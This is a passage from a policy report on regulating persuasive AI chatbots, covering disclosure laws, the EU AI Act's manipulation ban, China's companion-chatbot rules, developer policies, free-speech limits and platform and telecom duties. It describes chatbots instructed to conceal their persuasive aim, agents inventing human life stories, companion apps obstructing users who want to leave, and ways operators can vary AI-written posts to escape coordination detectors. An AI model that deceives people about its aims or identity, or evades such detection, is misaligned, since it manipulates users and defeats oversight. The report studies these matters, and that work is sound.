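California legislators tried to tighten the law with AB 410. The bill would have required bots to disclose at first contact that they are bots and to answer questions about their identity truthfully, according to BillTrack50. A committee held it back in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410*.

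North Dakota's law, *House Bill No. 1167*, has been in force since 1 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Mandating disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence in political communications*. The law covers text, but it requires disclosure only if the operator used AI to "visually or audibly impersonate a human". A cloned voice clearly meets that condition, but an agent that types in the candidate's style arguably doesn't, since nobody sees or hears a human.

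New Jersey's proposal fits campaign texting much better. The National Law Review reports that it covers text and applies to information about a candidate's accomplishments, policy positions or qualifications, which is most of what a campaign's agent talks about. The proposal was still a bill in mid-2026.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell them that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't require a company to disclose that it wants users to stay longer. A chatbot that begs adults not to leave can comply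 with the disclosure rule as long as they know it is an AI.

Other states mostly regulate commerce or faked recordings. Utah's rule covers suppliers that use generative AI with consumers in connection with a transaction, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. It presumably doesn't cover a campaign that asks only for a vote. Colorado's broader law had not yet taken effect in early 2026, according to the same article. Maine also has a chatbot disclosure law, and New York has rules for companion chatbots, according to MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026*. WashU Law's *Political Media* lists many state laws on AI in politics, but a large share, such as South Dakota's, concern deepfakes.

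### One chatbot with three different notices

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults each exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-5.6 and used the facts-and-evidence prompt from the *Science* experiments, which also tells the model to hide its goal. The chatbot's server had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to it.

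| Notice | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat, and a banner during it | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The third group's card stated that the chatbot was instructed to change the participant's opinion, and named the position the chatbot would argue for. It also quoted the first part of the system prompt and stated that the chatbot had orders not to reveal its aim. Participants who got a card had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds.

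A study may find "no difference" only because it was too small to detect one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore decided in advance to treat any effect of the label below 3.7 points as negligible, and their data ruled out a larger effect. After adjustment for people's starting attitudes, the label changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with a plausible range from −2.0 to 2.1. Disclosing the purpose and instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone, with a range from 4.4 to 9.3.

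The study had no group that talked about something unrelated, so the shifts in the table are before-and-after changes that may partly have other causes, such as answering the same questions twice. This doesn't affect the comparison between notices, which the researchers assigned at random, but it could mean that "half" is an underestimate. If two points of every shift came from other causes, the full notice would have cut the persuasive effect from 10.6 points to 4.3, or by 59%.

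The researchers also picked policies on which AI had been especially persuasive before, so people would probably change their views less on an average topic. The full notice reduced persuasion about as much on the half of the policies where people were less persuadable (6.2 points) as on the other half (7.6 points).

### Why the label failed

People already knew they were talking to an AI without needing the label. In every group, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who got no notice falsely remembered an AI label. People also noticed the label, since 97.8% of the group that saw only the label recalled it correctly.

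That can't be the whole explanation, though, because learning that an AI is involved seems to matter little even to people who didn't already know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite Gallegos and colleagues (2026), who found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. They also cite Boissin and colleagues (2025), who found that conversations with an AI changed people's beliefs about equally whether they thought their partner was an AI or a human. Chen and colleagues' chatbot also did as well when it introduced itself as an AI as when it claimed to be human. These results suggest that people don't think an argument is worse because an AI wrote it.

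Knowing a chatbot's motive gives people a better reason for caution. People who saw the full notice were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. They also silently argued back more, felt more manipulated and liked the chatbot less, but they were not noticeably angrier. The researchers can't prove that arguing back caused the smaller shift in attitudes, because they asked about it only after measuring attitudes.

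This is more surprising because the researchers had presented the chat to everyone as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". Participants without the full notice could have worked out that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, yet it still moved them by about 13 points. Stating that aim explicitly may have turned a vague suspicion into something people kept in mind.

Or they may have reacted to the order to hide that aim. The full notice disclosed the purpose, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. An operator that never told its AI to conceal anything would have a less damaging notice to show, and might lose less of its persuasive effect.

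The experiment also couldn't measure how a notice affects reach, because participants were paid to stay. Hardly anyone left on seeing a card, and the group with the full notice wrote slightly more messages than the group without one, 3.4 on average compared with 3.0. But a voter who reads in the first text that an AI has been instructed to change her mind may not answer. If the notice halved the effect of each conversation and also put off a third of the people who would have replied, the campaign would keep only a third of its influence.

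### A general warning

Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested a simpler intervention in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models make honest mistakes but can also have other motives, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. In the first of two studies, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

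Across both studies, the warning reduced the shift in people's views by 48%, with a plausible range from 37% to 60%. The average reduction was only about two points on the 100-point scale, compared with nearly seven in the British experiment. These chatbots moved people less to begin with, at least on some topics, so the same percentage reduction amounts to fewer points.

Some people in the second study also learned which side the AI would argue for. Together, the two disclosures lowered the shift by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. Each estimate has a margin of error of more than three points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the extra detail. Still, the results suggest that much of the protection comes from warning people that a chatbot may have a motive, which an "AI-generated" label doesn't do.

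Warnings work better in some settings than in others. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and labels made little difference, perhaps because shoppers had no opinion to defend and didn't mind that the shop was promoting certain books.

Schools, newspapers or election authorities can give a general warning without the operator's help. But the participants in these studies read the warning just before they started chatting, whereas a school lesson might come months before the conversation, and nobody knows how long the warning's effect lasts.

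### Borrowing from the rules for political advertising

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that regulators follow another EU law, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising. It requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. An advertiser that uses personal data to decide who sees an advertisement must also explain the main criteria and the logic behind them. The researchers argue that the same approach could apply to AI chatbots, which the regulation doesn't cover. The operator would add the AI's purpose and instructions to the identity notice that Article 50 already requires.

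Such a notice can fit in a single text message. In Wisconsin it might have read, "I'm an AI. Defend Our Courts told me to win your vote for Chris Taylor. We picked you because you seem undecided." The group's real text left out the aim and the targeting. Explaining the targeting could be useful even though tailored arguments add little persuasion, because voters would learn what the campaign thinks it knows about them.

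The experiment supports only part of this proposal. All its participants knew that a campaign was behind the chat, which is close to what a sponsor label would tell them, and most of the persuasive effect remained. The protection came from telling participants what the operator had instructed the AI to do, which the advertising regulation doesn't require. Nobody has tested the effect of explaining the targeting.

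Instructions are also harder to disclose than a sponsor's name. A system prompt can run to many pages and may contain a campaign's strategy, which rivals could read if it were published. A summary would be more practical, but the operator could word it to make its aims sound harmless. An operator can also change the prompt in the middle of a conversation, so a notice that was accurate at the start may become wrong. Even the full prompt would not show a slant that came from post-training.

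### Liars, tired readers and honest campaigns

The most harmful operators are the least likely to tell the truth about their purpose. Scammers and covert propagandists already hide who they are, and a disclosure law won't stop them from doing so. It could even give them an advantage over rivals who obey it, because the chatbot in the British experiment moved people twice as far without the full notice as with it. People used to seeing notices may also assume that a chatbot without one is neutral. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr concede that a purpose notice can mislead, and they conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

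Notices may also stop working once people see them everywhere. Participants saw an unfamiliar card once and had to wait before continuing, but few people would read the fiftieth such card as carefully. The European Commission calls this problem "banner blindness" and advises providers to fit their notices to the situation. This is a reason to keep the full notice for AI instructed to persuade, instead of attaching it to every chatbot.

 

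Disclosure could make good causes less persuasive too. A health service that uses AI to help people quit smoking would have to show the same kind of notice as a lobby group, and people who argue back may argue against good reasons as well as bad ones. Participants who saw the full notice also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it, each by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider this more worrying than the lost persuasion, because the resentment might spread to the cause itself. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's trust in AI generally after their warning, but they did not test whether the warning makes people less receptive to accurate and useful advice.

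Honest campaigns would still keep much of their influence. The remaining 6.3 points are close to the 6.9 that professional canvassers achieved in the contest with human experts, although the comparison favors the chatbot because it argued for policies on which opinions were especially easy to change. Some of the resentment may also come from the instruction to conceal the aim, and a health service has no reason to give one. If an argument persuades people only while they don't know its purpose, the lost persuasion is partly manipulation under the definition used by Smith and Eslami, who object to hidden aims.

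### What identity disclosure can still do

One reason to tell people they are talking to an AI, apart from making them harder to persuade, is consent. Some people don't want to confide in a machine, or would tell it less, whether or not it changes their opinions. Users of the Chinese dating apps paid to exchange messages with personas that the studio advertised as human, and the Iranian activist's contacts thought they were discussing politics with a friend. A truthful notice would have removed their main reason to talk. The British experiment's results don't apply to people like these, because nearly everyone in it recognised the chatbot as an AI.

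Disclosure can also help people hold operators accountable, provided the notice names whoever is behind the AI, as the Commission asks of agents in its guidelines. A voter who gets a false answer about a polling place then knows whom to complain to. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can report it to the authorities.

Enforcement is easier too, because a missing notice is much simpler to prove than manipulation. California's bot law requires a prosecutor to show what the operator intended, whereas a tester can check compliance with Article 50 by starting a conversation, asking whether the other side is human and saving the answer. This could be particularly useful against romance scams, which content filters failed to recognise because no single message looked fraudulent. A false claim to be human is contained in one message, which the scammer often has to send weeks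 before asking for money.

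## Bans on manipulation and limits on political persuasion

Disclosure rules do not restrict the methods an operator uses to influence people. The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some kinds of manipulation. The maximum fine for breaking this ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than twice the maximum for failing to disclose an AI.

### What the EU bans

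The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) and has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* followed two days later. They set out four conditions that a practice must meet to be illegal under the ban.

The easiest condition to meet is that someone supplies or uses an AI system, which covers both the company that built a texting agent and the campaign that rents it.

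The system must also use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice, work outside conscious awareness. Text messages offer few opportunities for them. Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine free choice, typically by exploiting a bias or a weakness. The Commission counts them even if the person notices the attempt but can't resist it. Nobody has to intend the manipulation either, since a model can learn to manipulate from its training data or because manipulative responses got good ratings.

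Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission makes an allowance for models that get things wrong by accident, but not for systems meant for or used in sensitive contexts, such as elections. A campaign could therefore have trouble excusing its agent's errors as accidents. The most persuasive chatbots in the *Science* experiments made many errors.

The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must make them appreciably less able to reach an informed decision, so that they make one they otherwise wouldn't have. The Commission borrows from consumer law here. Authorities need only show that such an effect is likely. Even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. Authorities normally consider the average person in the targeted group, but they can examine the effect on one individual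 if the system tailors its messages.

Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The main types of harm are physical, psychological, financial and economic. The number of people affected and whether the harm can be undone both matter, but the effect on each individual must also be significant. Broader harm to society appears in the guidelines only as something that may compound the other types.

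### Two campaign agents and a scammer

| Condition | Campaign agent that argues with true facts | Campaign agent that invents a life story | Scammer's AI that invents a life story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | Probably not | Yes, deception | Yes, deception |
| Distorted decision | Probably not | Arguably | Yes |
| Significant harm | No | Probably not | Yes, if the victim loses a lot of money |
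| Illegal under Article 5(1)(a) | No | Probably not | Yes |

It is almost certainly legal for a campaign's agent to correctly tell a voter that the incumbent voted to close the local hospital. The Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about the system's objectives, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to judge for themselves. An agent that hides its instruction to win votes doesn't fit that description, and one that leaves out why the hospital closed might mislead the voter with true facts. But for the ban to apply, the authorities would still have to show a distorted decision and significant harm.

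Now suppose the agent claims that its own mother died because the hospital closed. That is a deceptive technique, and the voter may give weight to testimony from somebody who doesn't exist. The case would probably fail for lack of harm, because voting for a different candidate doesn't injure the voter or cost them money. A regulator could argue that deceiving a million voters damages democracy, but the Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are high. The agent would still break the separate disclosure rule if it posed as a human. The AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, with their invented identities, would raise the same difficulty in showing harm.

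The harm condition also exempts well-meant manipulation. For example, the Commission considers significant harm unlikely when a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking.

EU law protects shoppers more than voters, because consumer law prohibits misleading commercial practices that are likely to change what people buy but doesn't apply to votes. Consumer law doesn't require significant harm, so it can cover a chatbot that secretly promotes a mediocre novel, which does too little harm to each buyer for Article 5(1)(a) to apply.

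No authority appears to have publicly fined anyone under Article 5(1)(a) yet. National authorities are responsible for most of the enforcement, and many countries were slow to set them up. Member states had to designate theirs by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list contained contact points for only eight of the 27. The Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the bans only on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

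The Council of the EU says the Commission must also assess every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the bans added in 2026 cover AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual material or child sexual abuse material, so they do not address persuasion.

### China's rules on emotional chatbots

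China regulates a narrower group of products in more detail. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) presented draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that they might apply only to AI companions or to nearly all chatbots.

Five Chinese government bodies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The final text covers only services with ongoing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), customer service, question answering and work assistants are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

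The draft would have banned services from inducing users to make unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps". The final version forbids inducing such decisions through emotional manipulation or other means, but only if they harm the user's legitimate rights and interests. China's rule therefore requires harm, as the EU's does, but the harm doesn't have to be significant.

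The Chinese rules are much more specific about dependence than the EU's ban is. Providers must not flatter users so much that the users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. They must not design a service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or cause addiction. They have to remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and they can't offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. The draft also banned imitations of an elderly user's relatives, but the final text does not.

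When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. This would rule out the messages De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps using to keep users from leaving when they said goodbye. Those messages would be hard to punish under Article 5(1)(a), because keeping someone for another minute rarely does significant harm. However, the Commission's examples of psychological harm include companions that make people emotionally dependent.

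The fines are small, up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations and twice that if they harm someone's life or health. Authorities can also order a provider to shut the service down, which is a far greater threat to a large company. The rules protect users from companies, but they also ban content that violates "socialist core values" or incites subversion, which lets the state decide which political arguments a companion may make.

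### What AI developers forbid

Developers can prohibit uses of their models that no law bans. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid political campaigning, lobbying and election interference, so a campaign that ran a texting agent on OpenAI's models would violate the policies even if every message was true. The policies also restrict false online engagement and require disclosure of automated systems, according to Jaidka and Ahmed.

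Anthropic used to forbid all campaign and lobbying content too. In September 2025 it relaxed the rule to allow legitimate political discussion and policy research, but kept the ban on deceiving voters and targeting them for campaigns. An agent that texts hand-picked undecided voters probably falls under that ban. Both companies also prohibit covert influence operations.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, let them write persuasive political material for a general audience, but not material that exploited the characteristics of particular people or groups. That rule makes sense as a protection for vulnerable people, but it wouldn't make a chatbot much less persuasive, because tailoring messages added little in the experiments.

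In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The values are human agency, faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within limits that OpenAI sets. A persuasive agent puts these values in tension because the operator intends to change the user's mind and the user may not want that.

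Developers disagree about whether persuasion is one of AI's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for testing models for severe risks before release, originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The revised version covers only risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and that it would address it through the Model Spec, its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

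Google DeepMind, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The addition addresses models that someone could misuse to substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. It built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people, and the company described its approach as exploratory.

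The evidence since then partly supports OpenAI. Most of the change in opinion faded within months, and no campaign has visibly swung an election with AI conversations. But an election result is hard to undo, even if the voters who decided it change their minds a few months later. OpenAI's decision also has a practical drawback, because usage policies bind its customers but don't show the public how persuasive a new model is before its release.

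The Shanghai AI Laboratory also treats manipulation as a severe risk. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that a training method reduced opinion-shift scores by up to 62%. The training was meant to make models less vulnerable to persuasion, and the tests had language models persuade other language models, so the result doesn't show that a developer could make a chatbot less persuasive to people.

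### Limiting persuasion itself

Lawmakers could also restrict persuasion that is neither deceptive nor harmful, for example by limiting the number of messages an operator sends. If Wisconsin had capped AI campaigning at 100,000 texts, Defend Our Courts would have had about 900 conversations instead of 10,000. At 3 switched votes per 100 conversations, it would have changed 27 votes instead of 300. The cap would have reduced the campaign's effect as intended, but only by a few hundred votes, and an operator could get around it by dividing the work among several groups. A cap also wouldn't restrain a consumer chatbot, because its users start the conversations.

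Capping how much the AI writes would do more to reduce persuasion in each conversation. An AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as a human debater was nearly a third less persuasive, but people also felt they had learned less from it, so such a cap would work partly by keeping people less informed.

Another option is to forbid operators from optimising a conversation against one person's reactions, which could mean banning software that predicts which reply will persuade someone most. In the *Science* experiments, such software helped open-weight models but added little to commercial ones. A stricter ban on the AI adapting to what people say would remove roughly the three points that conversation adds to a written message, but it would also stop a campaign from answering voters' questions.

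The narrower ban seems more useful for companion apps and shops than for political campaigns. Companies that run companion apps or shops can see within minutes whether a user stayed or bought something, so they have plenty of data for optimising each conversation, while campaigns rarely find out how anyone voted.

Limits on personal data would barely make individual conversations less persuasive, but they could make it harder to find the people most worth targeting. A campaign gains more from talking to undecided voters than to committed ones, and a scammer wants lonely people with savings. There are also good reasons, unrelated to persuasion, to protect personal data.

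Supplying a lot of information quickly seems to help persuasion most, and none of these measures addresses it. A government can hardly ban it without keeping useful facts from voters, which is a large part of the case against any limits on persuasion.

### The free-speech objection

The government should not protect voters from honest arguments they find convincing. Officials who could restrict arguments for being too persuasive would be tempted to start with their opponents'. A cap on AI conversations would also hurt well-known incumbents less than candidates like Ace Parsi in West Virginia, who had too few volunteers to reach most voters.

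American constitutional law strongly supports this objection. The First Amendment protects political speech more than almost any other kind. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending and rejected the idea that the government may restrict some speakers to make others relatively louder. A cap on AI conversations would rest on a similar rationale. Limits on data could also fail, since in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the court overturned a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using doctors' prescription records for marketing.

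Even an invented life story may have some First Amendment protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals. The defendant had lied about receiving the Medal of Honor.

Persuasive AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory to explain their reasons to GPT-4 Turbo, which then argued against them over three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The AI succeeded by responding to the evidence each person gave, so a broad ban on adapting arguments to individuals would outlaw this kind of conversation.

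These are good reasons not to limit honest persuasion, but they don't apply equally to every rule. A ban on impersonating people would barely hinder projects that correct conspiracy theories, since they don't need a false identity and AI seems to change beliefs about as well when people know it's AI. The *Alvarez* decision also allows punishment for lies told to obtain money, which covers the scams.

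Governments can sometimes restrict a means of communication regardless of what the messages say. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants challenged the American ban on automated calls to mobile phones. The Supreme Court struck down an exception for calls to collect government debts but left the ban in place. A limit on unsolicited AI messages that applied equally to charities, shops and candidates would have a better chance in court than one aimed at political persuasion.

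Courts have also not settled how far chatbots' words count as speech. In a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge declined in May 2025 to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The ruling probably wouldn't help a government restrict campaign agents, though, because a campaign that instructs an AI to argue for its candidate is expressing its own message.

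European courts allow more limits on political persuasion. The United Kingdom bans paid political advertising on television and radio, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight in *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013). The majority accepted that a country may keep wealthy groups from dominating a powerful medium. A European government could defend a cap on AI campaigning on the same grounds, but it would need evidence that AI campaigning is powerful, and the response rates in Wisconsin suggest that it is not.

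### Comparing AI with citizens' deliberation

Most of these rules depend on distinguishing good influence from bad, but people who disagree about politics will disagree about which changes of opinion are good. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging AI influence against deliberative polls, a process that people on all sides might accept. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers again. If talking to a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction, the paper treats that as an initial reason to think the influence is beneficial.

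The researchers tested the idea on 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The 4,088 participants each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed one of the 12 topics in the polls, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers asked the models to act as discussion partners and not to persuade.

About 44% of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. On average, opinion shifted in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, for both the political questions (*p* = 0.02) and the questions about how chatbots should behave (*p* = 0.01). The travel group showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some much better than others.

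The deliberative polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while the chatbot conversations left the gap about the same. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the chatbot conversations, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect flattery is the reason, since a chatbot may agree with users more readily than a person from the other party would, but they didn't test this.

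Deliberation is an imperfect standard. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefings. The polls also become outdated, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. A chatbot might also have better information than the citizens had, so moving people the opposite way from deliberation could be an improvement. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to match the polls.

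A dishonest chatbot can also shift opinion in the same direction as deliberation. If deliberation makes people more favourable to a carbon tax, a chatbot that invents statistics in favour of the tax would score well. The benchmark could help reveal whether a company has quietly slanted its chatbot, but a slant on one proposal would hardly change the average over 65, so investigators would have to examine each proposal separately. Hewitt and colleagues recommend doing so wherever the results differ greatly, and they would be especially concerned about differences that benefit the chatbot's developer. Half of their topics concern how chatbots should behave, and every developer has an interest in what the public thinks about that.

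## Duties on platforms, phone carriers and AI developers

Lawmakers can put duties on the companies that operators depend on, without having to decide which influence is acceptable. For example, a phone carrier can tell that it delivered versions of the same text to 10,000 people, which a voter who got only one of them has no way to see.

| What the operator needs | Who supplies it | What the supplier can observe | How an operator can avoid it |
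|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Social media platform | Public posts, contacts and log-in details of every account | Varied text, separate devices, stolen accounts |
| Phone numbers | Phone carrier | Sender, volume and wording of ordinary texts | Encrypted messaging apps |
| A model | AI developer | System prompts and replies | Open-weight models |

Such duties do little to stop a company from steering the users of its own chatbot, because the company supplies both the model and the channel.

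### What the EU requires of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these platforms must assess how their services could contribute to "systemic risks", such as harm to elections and public debate, and they must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks (Articles 34 and 35). The assessment must consider manipulation through fake accounts and automation. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and the European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

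The Digital Services Act doesn't specify how many fake accounts a platform must find. Outsiders can hardly judge whether a platform's efforts are reasonable, since nobody knows how many accounts it has missed. The European Commission has issued guidelines on protecting elections and is preparing a protocol for major incidents of information manipulation, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

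The first fine under the Act was for breaches that are easier to prove, and none of them was a failure to remove coordinated accounts. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue tick, running an inadequate advertising archive and failing to give researchers access to public data, as SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports. Anyone could buy the tick without a meaningful identity check, which the Commission thought might make impersonation easier.

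The Commission had opened the case on 18 December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). A case that takes two years can't stop an operation during an election campaign. The Commission also didn't publish its decision. The public could read it only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*).

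### How platforms detect coordination

To find accounts that behave too much alike, a detector records what each account does, such as which links it shares and when it posts. It then compares the accounts in pairs and groups those that match too closely.

Suppose a million accounts each share 50 links, picked at random from the same 10,000. The chance that two particular accounts have five or more links in common is about 1 in 220,000. But a million accounts form 500 billion pairs, so a detector that treats five common links as evidence of coordination would flag about 2.3 million pairs that matched by chance. If the detector requires ten, the expected number of chance matches falls to about 0.02.

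Members of the same church or fan club share more of the same links than they would by chance, for innocent reasons, so a detector also needs data on what is normal for such groups.

AI-written posts needn't share any wording, and an operator can vary the posting times and have each persona share links that suit its invented interests. The accounts may then overlap no more than those of real people do.

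The accounts still have a common aim. If the operator edits their shared instructions, they may all change subject or tone within hours. In an earlier version of their paper, Schroeder and colleagues suggested that detectors should track topics over time and flag these simultaneous shifts. But real people also change topic together when news breaks, and an operator could spread the change over several days.

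Platforms can also use other evidence, such as shared devices and account creation dates. In the "Tech and Tariffs" case, OpenAI found that the suspicious X accounts quoting one post had all been created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them independently. On encrypted services such as WhatsApp, the platform can't compare the wording of messages, so it has to rely on clues such as how many strangers an account contacts.

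### Phone numbers and bulk texts

In the United States, anyone who sends bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers must register with the phone industry. Carriers have blocked all texts from unregistered numbers of this kind since February 2025, according to CallHub's *10DLC Registration*. The Campaign Registry, which manages registration for the major carriers, has each sender's legal name, address and tax number checked, as the communications company SignalWire explains.

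Since 17 February 2026, political committees have also needed a token from Campaign Verify, a non-partisan nonprofit that confirms their identity. Bandwidth, another communications company, says the requirement covers ten-digit, toll-free and short-code numbers. According to Prompt's *What is Campaign Verify?*, tokens aren't available to charities, businesses or 501(c)(4) nonprofits, many of which campaign on political issues. These groups presumably have to satisfy the carriers in other ways.

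These checks are mostly the industry's own practice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires companies that carry voice calls to vet their customers but only encourages this for texts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). The FCC also declined to require technology that would confirm where a text came from, because it considered the available methods immature. Its rules on blocking suspicious numbers don't cover iMessage, WhatsApp or RCS, the newer standard for phone messages.

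Registration helps carriers trace senders who break the rules and hinders scammers who need many numbers. It checks who the sender is but doesn't limit what a registered sender's AI may say to voters.

Federal law is stricter for voice calls. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so calling a mobile phone with one generally requires the recipient's prior consent. A few weeks earlier, thousands of voters in New Hampshire had received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden suggested they skip the primary. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, later agreed to pay $1 million and to verify its customers' information more thoroughly.

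The ruling doesn't cover texts, which need consent only if the sender uses an autodialer. The Act defines an autodialer as equipment that stores or produces phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". The Supreme Court read this definition narrowly in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), so software that texts people from a voter file usually falls outside it. Political texts sent manually don't need consent either, according to the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules Consumer Guide*. That helps campaigns in which a person sends the first text and an AI answers the replies.

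Joe Shields has petitioned the FCC to close part of this gap by treating a texting system as an autodialer if a human only clicks "send" on thousands of messages an hour. The FCC invited comments on the petition in September 2026. If it agreed, campaigns that text this way would need consent before the first message. The change might not survive in court, because federal trial courts no longer have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the Act after *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025).

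No federal rule appears to specifically cover text conversations written by AI. In 2024 the FCC proposed that AI-generated calls and texts begin with a disclaimer. The American Association of Political Consultants objected in its *Advocacy Update* that small campaigns might struggle with the cost and that voters could lose interest before reaching the message. No final rule seems to have followed. A bill in Congress, H.R. 1027, would require disclosure when robocalls use AI to imitate a human, but it was still pending in May 2026.

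The FCC may relax its rule on voice calls. In August 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked it to let political callers use AI voices in calls to mobile phones without consent, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). The group told the Associated Press that this would help campaigns speak to voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, ABC News reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation".

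The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) listed the request as pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterms. If the FCC grants it, a campaign could have AI agents call millions of voters without their consent and talk to those who answer.

Fines don't deter illegal callers much. The FCC can't go to court to collect its own fines, and the Department of Justice actively pursued two of the nine cases the FCC referred to it between 2018 and late 2023. Cutting off access to the phone network is more effective. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 voice providers from a register, and other companies must refuse calls from providers that aren't on it. Text messaging has no equivalent register.

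### What AI developers can see and do

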